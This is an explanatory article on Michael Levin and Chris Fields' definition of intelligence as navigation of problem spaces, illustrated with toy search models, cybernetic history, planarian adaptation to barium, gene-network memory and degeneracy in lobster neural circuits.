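# Intelligence defined as competent navigation of problem spaces

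## What does it mean to define intelligence as navigation of a problem space?

Defining intelligence as navigation of a problem space means that a system is intelligent to the degree that it can reach the same goal by different means. The definition comes from theoretical biology, and its main proponents are the biologist Michael Levin and his collaborator Chris Fields, both of Tufts University. A person who finds another way home when roadworks block the usual street is intelligent in this sense, and a rat that finds a new path through a maze is too. A group of cells that builds a normal organ from an abnormal start might also be intelligent to some degree. Brains and language can help a system navigate, but the definition does not require them.

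*Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) broadens what counts as a space in which something can act, then defines intelligence as competency in navigating such a space. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) similarly defines intelligence as "the degree of competency of navigating any space" towards desirable regions, without getting stuck in places that are only locally good. Levin presents this as one definition among many, and prefers it because experimenters can apply it to unfamiliar systems.

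The proposal competes with two older ways of identifying intelligence. Many people judge animals and machines by how closely their reasoning resembles that of humans. Others judge them by their behaviour, which in practice means how their bodies move through three-dimensional space. Fields and Levin think both approaches tie the concept to familiar cases and will not last. Engineers already combine living tissue with machinery, and these hybrids have no relatives whose abilities could help us guess theirs.

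Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, adds that people readily notice intelligence in medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds because human sense organs face outwards. If people had something like a tongue that faced into the bloodstream, Levin suggests, they would find it natural to see their liver and kidneys as clever. The thought experiment makes a good case that people are biased in what they notice. It is weaker evidence that the organs are clever, since a person with such a tongue might equally conclude that the kidneys are well-built regulators.

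### The parts of the definition

Fields and Levin define a space as a collection of states with some notion of how far apart they are. For example, geneticists measure the distance between two DNA sequences by counting the letters at which they differ. A space becomes a problem space when some of its states are goals and a system can move from one state to another.

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) uses the example of a thirsty person whose goal is to have water. The person might open the refrigerator at home, ask a waiter in a restaurant, or light a fire on a desert island to attract a passing ship. The person's state is where they are and what they have available. A move is anything they can do to change that state, and an obstacle is whatever makes a move fail, such as an empty refrigerator. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next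 move, and it need not involve any thought. Bacteria, for example, find food by swimming straight for a while and then tumbling into a new direction, which Fields and Levin count as a search strategy.

"Goal" also implies less here than in ordinary speech. Pezzulo and Levin use it to mean a preferred state towards which a system moves, whether or not the system knows it has one.

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), set these parts out formally. They write a problem space as

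P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩

where S is the set of states, including the starting states and the goal states. O is the set of operators, or moves, each of which has a cost. C, for constraints, lists the moves that are impossible in particular states. E is an evaluation, a number for how good each state is for the system. H is the horizon, the number of moves that the system can look ahead. An obstacle is then an extra entry in C that comes to light only when it falls within the horizon, and intelligence is the capacity to search effectively for goal states in spite of such obstacles.

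### A row of five states

Suppose, for example, that a system has five possible states, A to E, arranged in a row, and can move only to a neighbouring state. Each state has a viability, a number for how well the system does there. The system starts at A, and its goal is E.

| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

A greedy climber moves only when a neighbouring state is better than its current one. It steps from A to B and stops because C is worse. B is a local maximum, which means it is better than its neighbours but not the best state in the row.

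A blind walker ignores viability and steps left or right at random, except at A, where a wall forces it to step to B. It always reaches E eventually. Getting from A to B takes 1 step. At B it has an even chance of going back, so the average number of steps from B to C, call it t, satisfies t = 1 + ½(1 + t), which gives t = 3. The same reasoning gives an average of 5 steps from C to D and 7 from D to E, so the whole trip takes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 steps on average.

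A navigator that accepts the temporary loss at C reaches D, at 4, which is better than B, at 3. To do this, it only has to look two moves ahead from B. It differs from the greedy climber only in that the climber looks one move ahead.

In a row this short, a blind walk takes few steps to reach the goal. But the average number of steps is the square of the distance, so a goal 100 moves away would take 10,000 steps. Chis-Ciure and Levin measure intelligence by comparison with blind search.

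Levin's example of a drop like the one at C is a dog whose goal lies on the far side of a fence. The dog can reach it only by going around the fence, which means first moving further away from the goal. For Levin, a system's degree of intelligence depends roughly on how well it can use memory and prediction to make such detours, accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. He regards this as a measurable kind of patience and pictures the loss as an energy barrier the system must cross.

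A single successful detour proves little, though. A system that always stepped to the right would also reach E in 4 moves, with no sensitivity to viability. To distinguish it from a navigator, an experimenter would have to change the space, for instance by blocking the way from D to E and opening a side path. A greedy climber that occasionally moved at random would also get past C, but more slowly on average. Levin therefore looks for two abilities that a single run can't show: reaching a goal from different starting points (plasticity) and reaching it despite disturbances (persistence).

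### Spaces inside the body

The example does not depend on what the five states are, so Fields and Levin can apply the definition to the body.

Gene-expression space, also called transcriptional space, contains every pattern of gene activity a cell could have. For two genes, it is a flat map with one gene's activity plotted east–west and the other's north–south. If each gene suppresses the other, the cell will often settle in one of two corners, where one gene is active and the other quiet. Each corner is an attractor, a state the system tends to return to after a disturbance. A real cell has thousands of genes, so its map has thousands of dimensions. Sunbathing moves skin cells through this space by changing the activity of genes that govern pigment, which darkens the skin.

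Physiological space is the space of internal working states, such as ion levels, voltages and hormone concentrations. After a sugary meal, the body moves through this space as blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin, and blood sugar falls again. This is an example of homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a set value by detecting and correcting deviations. Fields and Levin describe an implanted smart insulin pump, which does part of the same job, as a simple robot that navigates a problem space.

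Anatomical space, or morphospace, is the space of possible body shapes and arrangements of organs. Three numbers can describe many coiled shells: how fast the tube widens with each turn, how far it lies from the axis, and how fast it travels along the axis. Each of these shells is a point in a three-dimensional morphospace. A cut on a finger moves the skin through anatomical space, away from its usual shape, and cells then move it back toward that shape by dividing and migrating until they close the gap.

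Biologists have long drawn such maps to organise data, but Fields and Levin propose that the cell or tissue navigates the map as an agent. They acknowledge that most of their colleagues regard a path through gene-expression space as only a description of a physical process. A stone rolling down a hill also traces a path through a space of positions, so the word "navigation" is justified only if the system corrects its course after being pushed off it. Who draws the map is also disputed, since Fields and Levin hold that problem spaces depend on an observer.

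### William James and the fixed end

Fields and Levin open their paper with a sentence they credit to the American philosopher and psychologist William James, citing *The Principles of Psychology* (1890): "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." The sentence does not appear in the book's opening chapter, where James sets out the idea, and is probably a later paraphrase. James writes there of "the fixed end, the varying means", and his criterion is "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". Levin elsewhere quotes James in different words, and Pezzulo and Levin now say only that the definition is "attributed to" him.

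The paraphrase fits James's examples. James imagines a card covering the poles of a magnet. Iron filings press against the card for ever and never go round its sides, but Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. Similarly, air bubbles rising into an upturned jar of water lodge under its bottom and stay there, but a frog swims back down, away from the air it needs, until it finds the rim. Levin's dog makes the same kind of detour as the frog.

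James's view still differs from Levin's. James offered his criterion as a test for the presence of mind, and he thought that an intelligent agent's idea of its goal helps determine what it does. Levin wants to apply the test to development, but James observed that most people suppose automatic mechanisms produce the development of animals, as well as digestion and the growth of plants, even though all three are useful to the organism.

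James did, however, report experiments similar to Levin's. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord, arguing that a mere trigger for the right leg would not move the left. James set out their reasoning without endorsing it. Levin uses the same procedure on embryos and regenerating tissue, altering the machinery and checking whether it still produces the same result.

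Pezzulo and Levin have since wanted to broaden the definition to include both flexibility in reaching old goals and scalability, the capacity to take on entirely new problems and goals. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a fixed goal. If a system changes its goals, we can judge its success only against the goal it had at the time, which makes the test harder to run.

### Goals without minds

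James also cited the German philosopher Otto Liebmann, who argued that clockwork could never notice that it was running slow and try to correct itself. Half a century later engineers were building machines that did correct themselves. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one may interpret as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. They held that all such behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which signals from the goal reduce the remaining error. By this definition, a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but a clock is not, because it does not move towards a final condition.

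Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict the path of enemy aircraft. The device was not a success, but Pickering regards the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms. Fields and Levin trace their outlook back at least to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whom they credit with first showing how to treat an organism's exchange with its environment as an exchange of information. Their mathematics comes from active inference, a theory in which living systems act to keep their prediction errors small.

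The definition's notion of a goal comes from cybernetics. Such a goal requires neither a mind nor a cause in the future, because the current error determines the next correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that purpose in this sense is compatible with determinism, which matters to anyone who wants to speak of a cell's goals.

Feedback alone does not produce detours. A torpedo that only steered towards its target would run into a rock in its path, much as the filings press against the card. The greedy climber in the five-state row also uses feedback, and it stops at B. Rosenblueth and colleagues treated prediction as a further step. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. They ranked predictions by order, placing a stone's throw at a moving target above a chase because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and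 the target. Their 1943 work thus offered a graded scale of goal-directed behaviour that covered both machines and organisms.

### Search in a problem space

The term "problem space" comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied how people and computer programs solve problems. *Human Problem Solving* (1971), an article based on the last chapter of their book of the same name, distinguishes the task environment, which is the task as an experimenter would describe it, from the problem space, which is the solver's own way of setting up the task.

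Their program Logic Theorist found proofs in symbolic logic. To find the same proofs by brute force, it would have had to examine a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. Instead it used heuristics, rules of thumb for picking out promising moves, and typically searched trees of about 50 branches for its harder proofs. Simon and Newell concluded that selectivity mattered more than speed. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) said that the task of intelligence was to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". Chis-Ciure and Levin take this line as the core of their own project.

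The definition is attractive to a biologist because a cell has too many possible patterns of gene activity to try them all. If a cell had 20,000 genes and each could only be on or off, the number of possible patterns would have about 6,000 digits.

The theory does not transfer to cells unchanged, though. Simon and Newell described a solver that does one thing at a time and holds only a few symbols in short-term memory. They warned that a parallel system, such as a tissue in which millions of cells act at once, might look for solutions in different ways. It is also unclear what would count as a cell's own way of setting up a task. Simon and Newell could check their account of a problem space against people's behaviour step by step and write it as a working program, but a biologist has to infer a cell's problem space from outside.

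In the classical version, states and moves define the problem space, while constraints and evaluation belong to the strategy for searching it. Chis-Ciure and Levin make one change: they build constraints, evaluation and horizon into the space itself, because organisms often alter these directly. An organism that loosens a constraint therefore changes the problem it faces as well as its position in the space.

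### Basal cognition and multiscale competency

The definition belongs to basal cognition, a research programme that looks for sensing, memory and decision-making in cells and other systems without neurons, and asks how larger minds grew out of them. Levin uses "cognition" broadly, for the computations between perception and action that let a system use information beyond the present moment. Much of the case for studying such simple systems rests on the gradual development of minds. Every human began as an egg cell, and Pezzulo and Levin argue that there is no step in embryonic development at which chemistry suddenly becomes mind.

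Gradual change alone does not establish whether simple systems have cognition. A heap of sand grows grain by grain, but a single grain is not a small heap. Defenders of basal cognition therefore need evidence that simple systems themselves can reach goals flexibly.

Fields and Levin also claim that organisms have multiscale competency, meaning that each level of an organism solves problems in its own space. Molecular networks move through gene-expression space, groups of cells through anatomical space, and whole animals through ordinary three-dimensional space. Levin gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Skin cells on the paw touch the lever, and cells in the gut receive the nutrients. No cell does both, so the link between lever and food belongs to the rat as a whole.

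On this view, higher levels influence lower ones by changing which moves are easy, rather than by directing each move. Levin gives the example of a person who wants a healthier metabolism, so they lock the refrigerator at night and put the keys somewhere their midnight self will be too lazy to look. The midnight self still does whatever takes least effort, but this now serves the longer-term goal. Fields and Levin think that organs reshape the options of their cells in a similar way. In the five-state row, the equivalent would be to raise the viability of C from 1 to 3.5, so that even a greedy climber would walk all the way from A to E.

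This makes credit hard to assign. Someone who saw only the altered row would see a simple climber reach its goal every time, but couldn't tell whether an organ had smoothed the path during the animal's life or natural selection had done so over millions of years. These two explanations would lead to very different estimates of the organ's intelligence.

Fields and Levin also propose that evolution reused the same strategies in one space after another, from metabolism to body shape to movement, by keeping the feedback loop and swapping its sensors and effectors. Neurons share ion channels, electrical synapses and neurotransmitter machinery with much older kinds of cell. This is good evidence that evolution reused parts, but somewhat weaker evidence that it reused strategies. Levin separates such biological hypotheses from what he calls the "minds everywhere" commitments of his framework. A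 biologist can test how cells use electrical signals to coordinate the growth of a limb without deciding whether the cells are intelligent.

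## How do cells find workable states in gene-expression space?

A cell moves through gene-expression space by making more or fewer RNA copies of its genes. Biologists can estimate a cell's position in the space by counting these copies, which are called transcripts. Most of a cell's moves are responses that evolved in its ancestors. For example, when a gut bacterium runs out of glucose but milk sugar is available, it switches on the genes for digesting it. But some cells survive stresses that their ancestors probably never encountered, and it is much less clear how they find a pattern of gene activity that works.

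The difficulty of finding a workable state depends on how many genes have to change together. Suppose an animal has 20,000 genes, and its cells can survive a new poison by doubling the activity of the right ones. If changing one particular gene is enough, there are 20,000 options to test. If two genes have to change together, there are about 200 million possible pairs, and if ten do, there are about 3 × 10³⁶ possible sets. A cell that had tested one set per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10¹⁸ of them.

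These numbers hold only if getting nine of the ten genes right does no good. A bicycle lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if every dial clicked at its correct digit, a thief would need at most 100 tries. If each of the ten genes relieved some of the stress by itself, a cell could likewise find them one at a time in at most 200,000 tests. We therefore can't judge well how hard a search is from the size of the space unless we also know whether partial solutions help.

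### Flatworms that regrow their heads in barium

Fields and Levin take their example of such a search from planarians, freshwater flatworms that can regrow any lost body part, including the head. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, put *Dugesia japonica* planarians into a barium chloride solution. Potassium ions normally leak out of cells through membrane channels, which keeps the inside of the cell electrically negative. Barium blocks many of these channels, so the cell depolarises, meaning the voltage across its membrane shrinks.

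According to Chis-Ciure and Levin's account of the experiment, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours, leaving a clean wound across the body at eye level. According to the public record of the sequencing data, also titled *Regenerative adaptation to electrochemical perturbation in planaria*, the heads depolarised severely before their cells died by apoptosis, a process in which cells dismantle themselves. The researchers kept the headless worms in fresh barium solution. After about 15 days a blastema, or bud of new tissue, appeared, and by day 37 the worms had heads of normal shape. The new heads had a normal voltage, and barium no longer destroyed them.

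To find out what had changed, the team left worms in barium for 35 days, cut off the new heads and extracted their RNA. Each treatment had three samples of 25 pooled worms. They compared these with ordinary worms and worms that had gone 35 days without food, since hunger also changes gene activity. Of 138,026 known coding sequences, 1.98% differed at least twofold in activity in the tolerant heads.

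Many of the changes involved genes that control the movement of ions. Unlike ordinary heads, the tolerant heads made a channel called TRPMα. They made much less of several innexins, the proteins that form pores between neighbouring cells. They also changed their production of the BK channel, a potassium channel that barium does not block. The team concluded that the tolerant heads probably survive by moving positive ions in and out of their cells through other routes.

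A list of changed genes can't show which changes matter, so the team also used drugs. Blocking calcium or chloride channels prevented the initial head loss that barium causes. Inhibiting TRPM channels in worms that had already adapted made them lose their tolerance. This is good evidence that the worms need TRPM activity to withstand barium, but it doesn't show that TRPM activity would be enough without the other changes.

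The tolerance was also temporary. When adapted worms were returned to barium after 30 days in fresh water, they lost their heads within 24 hours. A mutation would not normally disappear in a month, so the worms had most likely changed how they used their genes rather than the genes themselves.

### How many genes changed?

Fields and Levin write that tolerant and ordinary heads differ in "only a handful of transcripts". Chis-Ciure and Levin put the number at about 2,700 (1.98% of 138,026 sequences), although a caption in their article mentions "a handful of genes". Both articles cite the 2019 experiment, whose data do not support "handful". However, 2,700 probably overstates the number of separate genes, because the 138,026 sequences likely include several versions or fragments of the same gene.

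Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, repeated the experiment with a control that the original lacked. A worm that has just regrown its head may show after-effects of regrowth even without exposure to barium. The team compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six intact worms and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water. They sequenced each worm separately instead of pooling them.

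This time only 132 of 39,721 genes differed in expression between the barium worms and the intact ones. Of these, 42 also differed in the worms that had regrown from tails, which leaves 90 that might be specific to barium. Part of the drop from 2,700 may come from the method, because the 2019 team sequenced heads and the 2026 team sequenced whole worms, in which unchanged tissue would dilute any change confined to the head. But the 2026 team also counted changes smaller than twofold, which should have made the list longer.

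Regrowth from a tail piece changed the expression of 1,853 genes relative to intact worms, far more than barium did. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that worms in barium may skip regeneration genes they don't strictly need to make a head, or may have used them before the team took its samples. A simpler possibility is that a worm growing from a tail piece has to rebuild much more of its body than one that has lost only its head.

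None of these counts measures the size of the search. If one regulatory gene controls 500 others, a cell can change 501 transcripts in a single move. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that ten of the 2,700 sequences must change together to produce tolerance, and the very high efficiency score they compute for the worms depends on this. They consider the assumption conservative because ten is much smaller than 2,700. But the experiment did not establish that ten genes had to change together, or that changing only nine would have been useless.

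The worms also started with some cells in workable states, since the tissue behind the eyes survived barium from the beginning. They still needed a state in which cells could both tolerate barium and make up a head, but finding one is a smaller problem than finding a tolerant state from nothing.

### An evolved response to depolarisation

Fields and Levin argue that planarians don't meet barium in the wild, so natural selection cannot have given them a specific response to it. They leave open how the worms solve the problem, but suggest that the cells may treat barium as a new case of a familiar problem, depolarisation. Tissue can depolarise for many reasons, including excitotoxicity, in which overstimulation damages nerve cells. If cells respond to the change in voltage whatever its cause, one evolved set of responses could deal with all of these cases.

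Fields and Levin describe this as "a very primitive form of meta-cognition", because the cells would be acting on a summary of events at the membrane instead of on the events themselves. The label seems generous, since a sprinkler also acts on a summary. If this explanation is right, most of the search happened during evolution, long before any worm was exposed to barium, and the worm applied an existing solution to a new problem.

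*Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that swims backwards when it meets barium, offers a possible precedent. *Long term adaptation of Ca2 dependent behaviour* reports that after 48 hours in a potassium solution, which depolarises the cell, *Paramecium* stopped responding to barium and took several hours in its normal medium to recover. Adaptation to potassium had carried over to barium, which also depolarises the cell. The cells' response to magnesium returned while they were still in potassium, so they had not simply become sluggish. *Paramecium* is only a distant relative of flatworms, though, and a change in swimming is much simpler than growing a new head.

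### Random exploration that stops when the stress falls

A cell might also find a workable state without a prepared response, by changing its gene activity at random while it is under stress. *Exploratory adaptation in large random networks* (Schreier, Soen and Brenner, 2017) showed in a computer model that this can work. The model is a large network of genes that regulate one another, and the network has to satisfy a constraint. Its configuration changes at random until it reaches a stable state that satisfies the constraint.

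No part of the network works out which change would help. A person who can't get comfortable in bed similarly shifts about until the discomfort stops, then lies still. In the 1940s the cyberneticist Ashby, whom Fields and Levin count among their forerunners, built a machine called the homeostat on the same principle. Whenever one of its needles left the permitted range, the machine changed its own connections at random until the needle came back.

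Random changes rarely lead to a workable state in a space with thousands of dimensions. Schreier and colleagues found that their networks adapted successfully only if they contained outgoing hubs, genes that influence many others, and that they did better if the hubs also regulated themselves. Hubs probably help because a change in one alters the expression of many genes at once in a coordinated way, so the network explores far fewer directions than it has genes. This would also explain how a short search could change so many transcripts.

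*Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation* (Freddolino, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proposes that each gene does its own searching. A gene's activity drifts at random, and the gene keeps changes that coincide with an improvement in the cell's overall health. The paper reports experimental evidence for this in yeast. The mechanism resembles the bicycle lock with clicking dials, except that thousands of dials turn at once and share a single click. A gene could therefore easily keep a useless change because another gene had just made a good one.

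The signal that stops the search matters because lack of oxygen and lack of nutrients can disturb different pathways, and a single overall measure of the cell's state would not tell them apart. *Computational modeling demonstrates that glioblastoma cells can survive spatial environmental challenges* applies Schreier and colleagues' theory to simulated cells of an aggressive brain cancer. Its model combines a global measure of the cell's state with measures of separate pathways.

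The best-known experiment on unprepared cells also used yeast. In *Genome-Wide Transcriptional Plasticity Underlies Cellular Adaptation to Novel Challenge*, Stern, Braun and colleagues (2007) took a gene that yeast needs to make the amino acid histidine and put it under the control of the system that digests the sugar galactose. They then gave the yeast no histidine and fed it glucose, which shuts that system down. Evolution could not have prepared the yeast for this link between glucose and histidine, because the researchers had just created it. But the cells adapted within about ten generations.

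More than 1,200 genes changed their activity as the yeast adapted, and many of them differed between repeats of the experiment. Random exploration predicts both results. If many patterns of activity work equally well, separate searches should end in different places and leave behind many irrelevant changes.

### Noise that moves cells between attractors

In both versions of random exploration, the cell can settle into states that did not exist as stable options before the stress. Attractor selection is more limited. The gene network stays as it is, with the attractors it already has, and random noise moves the cell from one to another. In its basic form the theory is a single equation:

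rate of change of *x* = *A* × *f*(*x*) + noise

Here *x* is the cell's pattern of gene activity, *f*(*x*) is the network's push towards a nearby attractor, and *A* is the cell's general activity, which is high when the cell is growing well. When *A* is high, the push is much stronger than the noise, so the cell stays where it is. If the cell starts to do badly, the push weakens and noise dominates until the cell happens to reach an attractor in which it grows well. *A* then rises again, and the stronger push keeps the cell there.

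In simple versions of the model, the average time before noise carries a cell out of an attractor grows roughly exponentially with activity, *A*, so a modest fall in activity can shorten the wait greatly. If a healthy cell with *A* = 1 waits about e¹⁰, or 22,000, units of time, an ailing cell with *A* = 0.2 waits about e², or 7. Cells therefore leave bad states quickly and good states rarely, without any sensor to distinguish them.

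In *Adaptive Response of a Gene Network to Environmental Changes by Fitness-Induced Attractor Selection*, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2006) built such a system in the bacterium *E. coli*. They gave it two artificial gene circuits that suppress each other, creating two attractors, one for each circuit. Each circuit produces an enzyme that the bacterium needs when a particular nutrient is missing. The circuits had no built-in mechanism for detecting which nutrient was missing, yet the cells mostly ended up in the state that supplied it.

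Those bacteria had only two attractors, and the researchers had made sure that one of them would solve the problem. For the theory to apply to flatworms, the worm's gene network must already have an attractor for a barium-tolerant head. The theory would then explain how the cells reach that attractor but not why it exists, though evolution might again explain that.

### Selection among cells

Bacteria often adapt to a poison because a few cells happen to tolerate it and then multiply. Fields and Levin reject this explanation for planarians because their cells don't turn over fast enough. By Chis-Ciure and Levin's figures, a headless worm has about 100,000 neoblasts, the stem cells from which it regrows, and each divides about every 30 hours. At that rate, one tolerant neoblast could leave up to 4,096 descendants after 12 rounds of division in the 15 days before the blastema appears.

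A population of 100,000 cells could also try a change in each of 20,000 genes about five times, but it could try only about one in 2,000 of the possible pairs of changes. Selection among cells is therefore hard to rule out if changing one gene is enough and daughter cells inherit the change in activity. It becomes implausible if several genes have to change together. Tolerance gained this way could still fade in fresh water if the inherited pattern of activity wears off over time.

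### What would separate the explanations?

The four explanations predict different things about worms that adapt separately, about how they get there, and about other stresses.

| Explanation | Separate worms should end up | On the way, researchers should see | Other stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved response to depolarisation | In nearly the same state | A short, repeatable sequence of changes | Other depolarising agents should change the same genes |
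| Random exploration | In varied states, unless very few work | Worms diverging and making false starts | Cells should sometimes solve artificial problems too |
| Attractor selection | In one of a few states | Sudden jumps after waits of varying length | Cells should adapt only if an existing attractor fits |
| Selection among cells | In similar states, if one gene is enough | A few tolerant cells multiplying | Adaptation should fail if several genes must change together |

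The best evidence so far on where the worms end up comes from Kapsetaki and colleagues, who sequenced each worm separately and so could compare individuals. They expected that worms adapting to barium might find different solutions and so vary more than intact worms, but they found no significant difference. The 12 barium worms fell into groups of ten and two. The researchers conclude that the data do not fit a large number of individual solutions and point to two attractors, although they regard the smaller group as suggestive only. Each of these worms had lived alone, so they could not have influenced one another. In a separate test, worms kept in groups of 30 differed consistently from isolated worms in only two transcripts.

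This convergence is evidence against an open-ended search like the one in yeast and fits an evolved response or a small set of attractors better, but it is not conclusive. The worms came from a clonal population, so they started in nearly the same state, and random searches from the same state may well reach the same solutions if few exist. The sample was also small. If one worm in twenty used a third solution, a sample of twelve would miss it more than half the time. And the team sequenced only worms that had regrown a complete head, which excludes any that responded differently and died.

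Sequencing destroys the worm, so researchers cannot track one worm's path through gene-expression space. They could instead expose many worms and sequence some each day. If cells explore at random, the worms' gene expression should diverge in the first days and then converge, while an evolved response should change it in the same way in every worm from the start. Sequencing single cells would show whether a few tolerant neoblasts were taking over. The timing may also vary more than the original account suggests, since some of the 2026 worms had complete heads by day 16, when those in the 2019 study had only just begun to form a blastema.

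A second experiment would use a different depolarising agent, such as a high concentration of potassium. If the worms have an evolved response to depolarisation, worms adapted to potassium should keep their heads when first exposed to barium, much as *Paramecium* lost its response to barium after time in potassium. The most demanding test would copy the yeast experiment by placing a gene the worm needs under the control of an unrelated regulatory system. If the worms solved that problem too, an evolved response to depolarisation could not explain their success.

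### Learning in models of gene networks

A cell could shorten its search if its gene network kept some trace of earlier stresses. Levin and several collaborators have looked for such traces in computer models that use equations or simple on/off rules to describe how the genes in a network affect one another. Chis-Ciure and Levin compare the procedure to Pavlov's experiments, in which a dog that has often heard a bell together with food begins to salivate at the bell alone. The researchers choose one gene to stand for the bell, another for the food and a third for the response. They stimulate the first two together, then check whether the bell gene alone can trigger the response.

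A very simple network can pass this test. Suppose it contains a memory gene that switches on when the bell and food genes are both active, and then keeps itself on. The response gene switches on when the food gene is active, or when the bell and memory genes are both active.

| Stimulus | Memory gene | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bell alone | Off | Off |
| Food alone | Off | On |
| Bell and food together | On | On |
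| Bell alone again | On | On |

The same stimulus has no effect in the first row and triggers the response in the last. The network's connections do not change in between, because the memory consists entirely of which genes are active. This differs from the usual picture of learning in brains, where connections between neurons grow stronger or weaker. A cell could therefore learn in this sense without any change to its DNA or regulatory wiring. Whether a switch that stays on counts as learning is part of a wider dispute about learning in single cells.

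In *Gene Regulatory Networks Exhibit Several Kinds of Memory*, Biswas and colleagues (2021) found this sort of conditioning, among other kinds of memory, in models of real gene networks from a range of organisms. In *Associative Conditioning in Gene Regulatory Network Models Increases Integrative Causal Emergence*, Pigozzi and colleagues (2025) trained 29 models of biological networks and measured how much better each network as a whole predicted its own future than its separate parts did. On average, this measure more than doubled after training.

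These simulations show that known patterns of gene regulation could support simple memory if the models are accurate, but not that living cells use it. An experimenter can stimulate a single gene in a model at exactly the right moment, whereas the same gene in a cell receives many other signals at once. The models also provide no direct evidence about the worms' response to barium. They would be relevant to it if, for instance, worms that had adapted once and then lost their tolerance regrew a tolerant head faster the second time.

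Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Automated Discovery Tools Reveal Diverse Behavioral Competencies of Biological Networks*, used simulated networks to study navigation more directly. To map the states a network can reach, their algorithm picks a target state, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, slightly changes that run's starting conditions and tries again. Random starting conditions are a poor way to map these states because many of them lead to the same few. The team then disturbed the networks along the way, for example by adding noise or blocking part of the route, and checked whether they still reached the same end states. Many networks could reach a wide range of end states, including some despite the disturbances.

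This is close to the test that Levin's definition calls for, since it varies both the starting point and the obstacles. Recovering from noise and pushes is the easier part, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. Getting past a blocked route is harder, and the iron filings in James's example could not do it. But the networks in these simulations settle into end states already built into their equations, and the researchers' algorithm does the exploring by choosing the starting conditions. The flatworms in barium had to reach a new state without such an algorithm.

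## How do cells and organs reach working states in physiological space?

Cells and organs reach working states in physiological space mainly through feedback, which corrects gaps between a quantity such as calcium or blood sugar and its target. The best-measured case is the nerve cell, where researchers can record the result directly as a pattern of electrical pulses. These pulses depend on ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane. The cell has to keep replacing its channels throughout its life. The flatworms in barium faced a physiological problem of this kind and solved it by changing their gene activity. Nerve cells also change gene activity when they make more or fewer channels, so physiological space overlaps with the space of gene activity.

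### One rhythm from many settings

Much of the evidence comes from the pyloric circuit of crabs and lobsters, which drives muscles at the exit of the stomach. Its cells fire in bursts of rapid pulses, with a pause after each burst. A pacemaker bursts first, then a cell called LP, then a group of cells called PY. The muscles work together only if the cells fire in this order.

In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a lobster has to tune the circuit. They reduced it to three model neurons joined by seven synapses, through which one neuron inhibits another. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the synapses could take five different strengths, and the other three could take six. They simulated all 5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

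About 20% of the circuits burst in the right order. The team then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the lobsters' normal range on every feature. Every combination of model neurons could produce a normal rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, had to be weak, as it is in the living animal.

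Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different structures do the same job. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* attributes it to a circuit having many more settings than its output has features. Many combinations of settings must therefore produce the same output, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

For the definition of intelligence, this means the goal is a large region, not a single point, but it doesn't show that anything navigates there. Each simulated circuit kept the settings it was given, and the researchers did the searching. When many settings work, reaching one of them is little evidence of skill at navigating. Someone who picked circuits from this collection at random would find a normal one after about 45 tries on average. The true search is probably much harder, because the team had already chosen its 16 model neurons from a database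 of almost 1.7 million.

It is also unclear how much of this freedom living animals use. Nowotny and Rabinovich's *Models Wagging the Dog* critically examines whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that real circuits must also work under the influence of many chemical signals, which could rule out some of the settings.

### Recovery in living circuits

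*Complex Parameter Landscape for a Complex Neuron Model* reports that measured conductances in the crab's neurons vary two- to fourfold, compared with up to 40-fold in models. A conductance measures how easily ions pass through all of a cell's channels of one type. Goaillard and Marder report in *Ion Channel Degeneracy, Variability, and Covariation in Neuron and Circuit Resilience* that neurons of the same type can behave reliably and similarly despite such differences.

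Experiments that disrupt the circuit and then wait give better evidence that a single animal can change its route, since variation between animals doesn't show this. Stolting and Beer (2026) bring together such experiments in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* When researchers isolate pyloric neurons in a dish, the cells fall silent and at first respond to stimulation with single pulses. After three days they respond with normal-looking bursts. When researchers leave the circuit whole but cut off its input from the rest of the nervous system, the rhythm stops and then returns over several days, sometimes coming and going before it settles. Recovered circuits often have different conductances than before.

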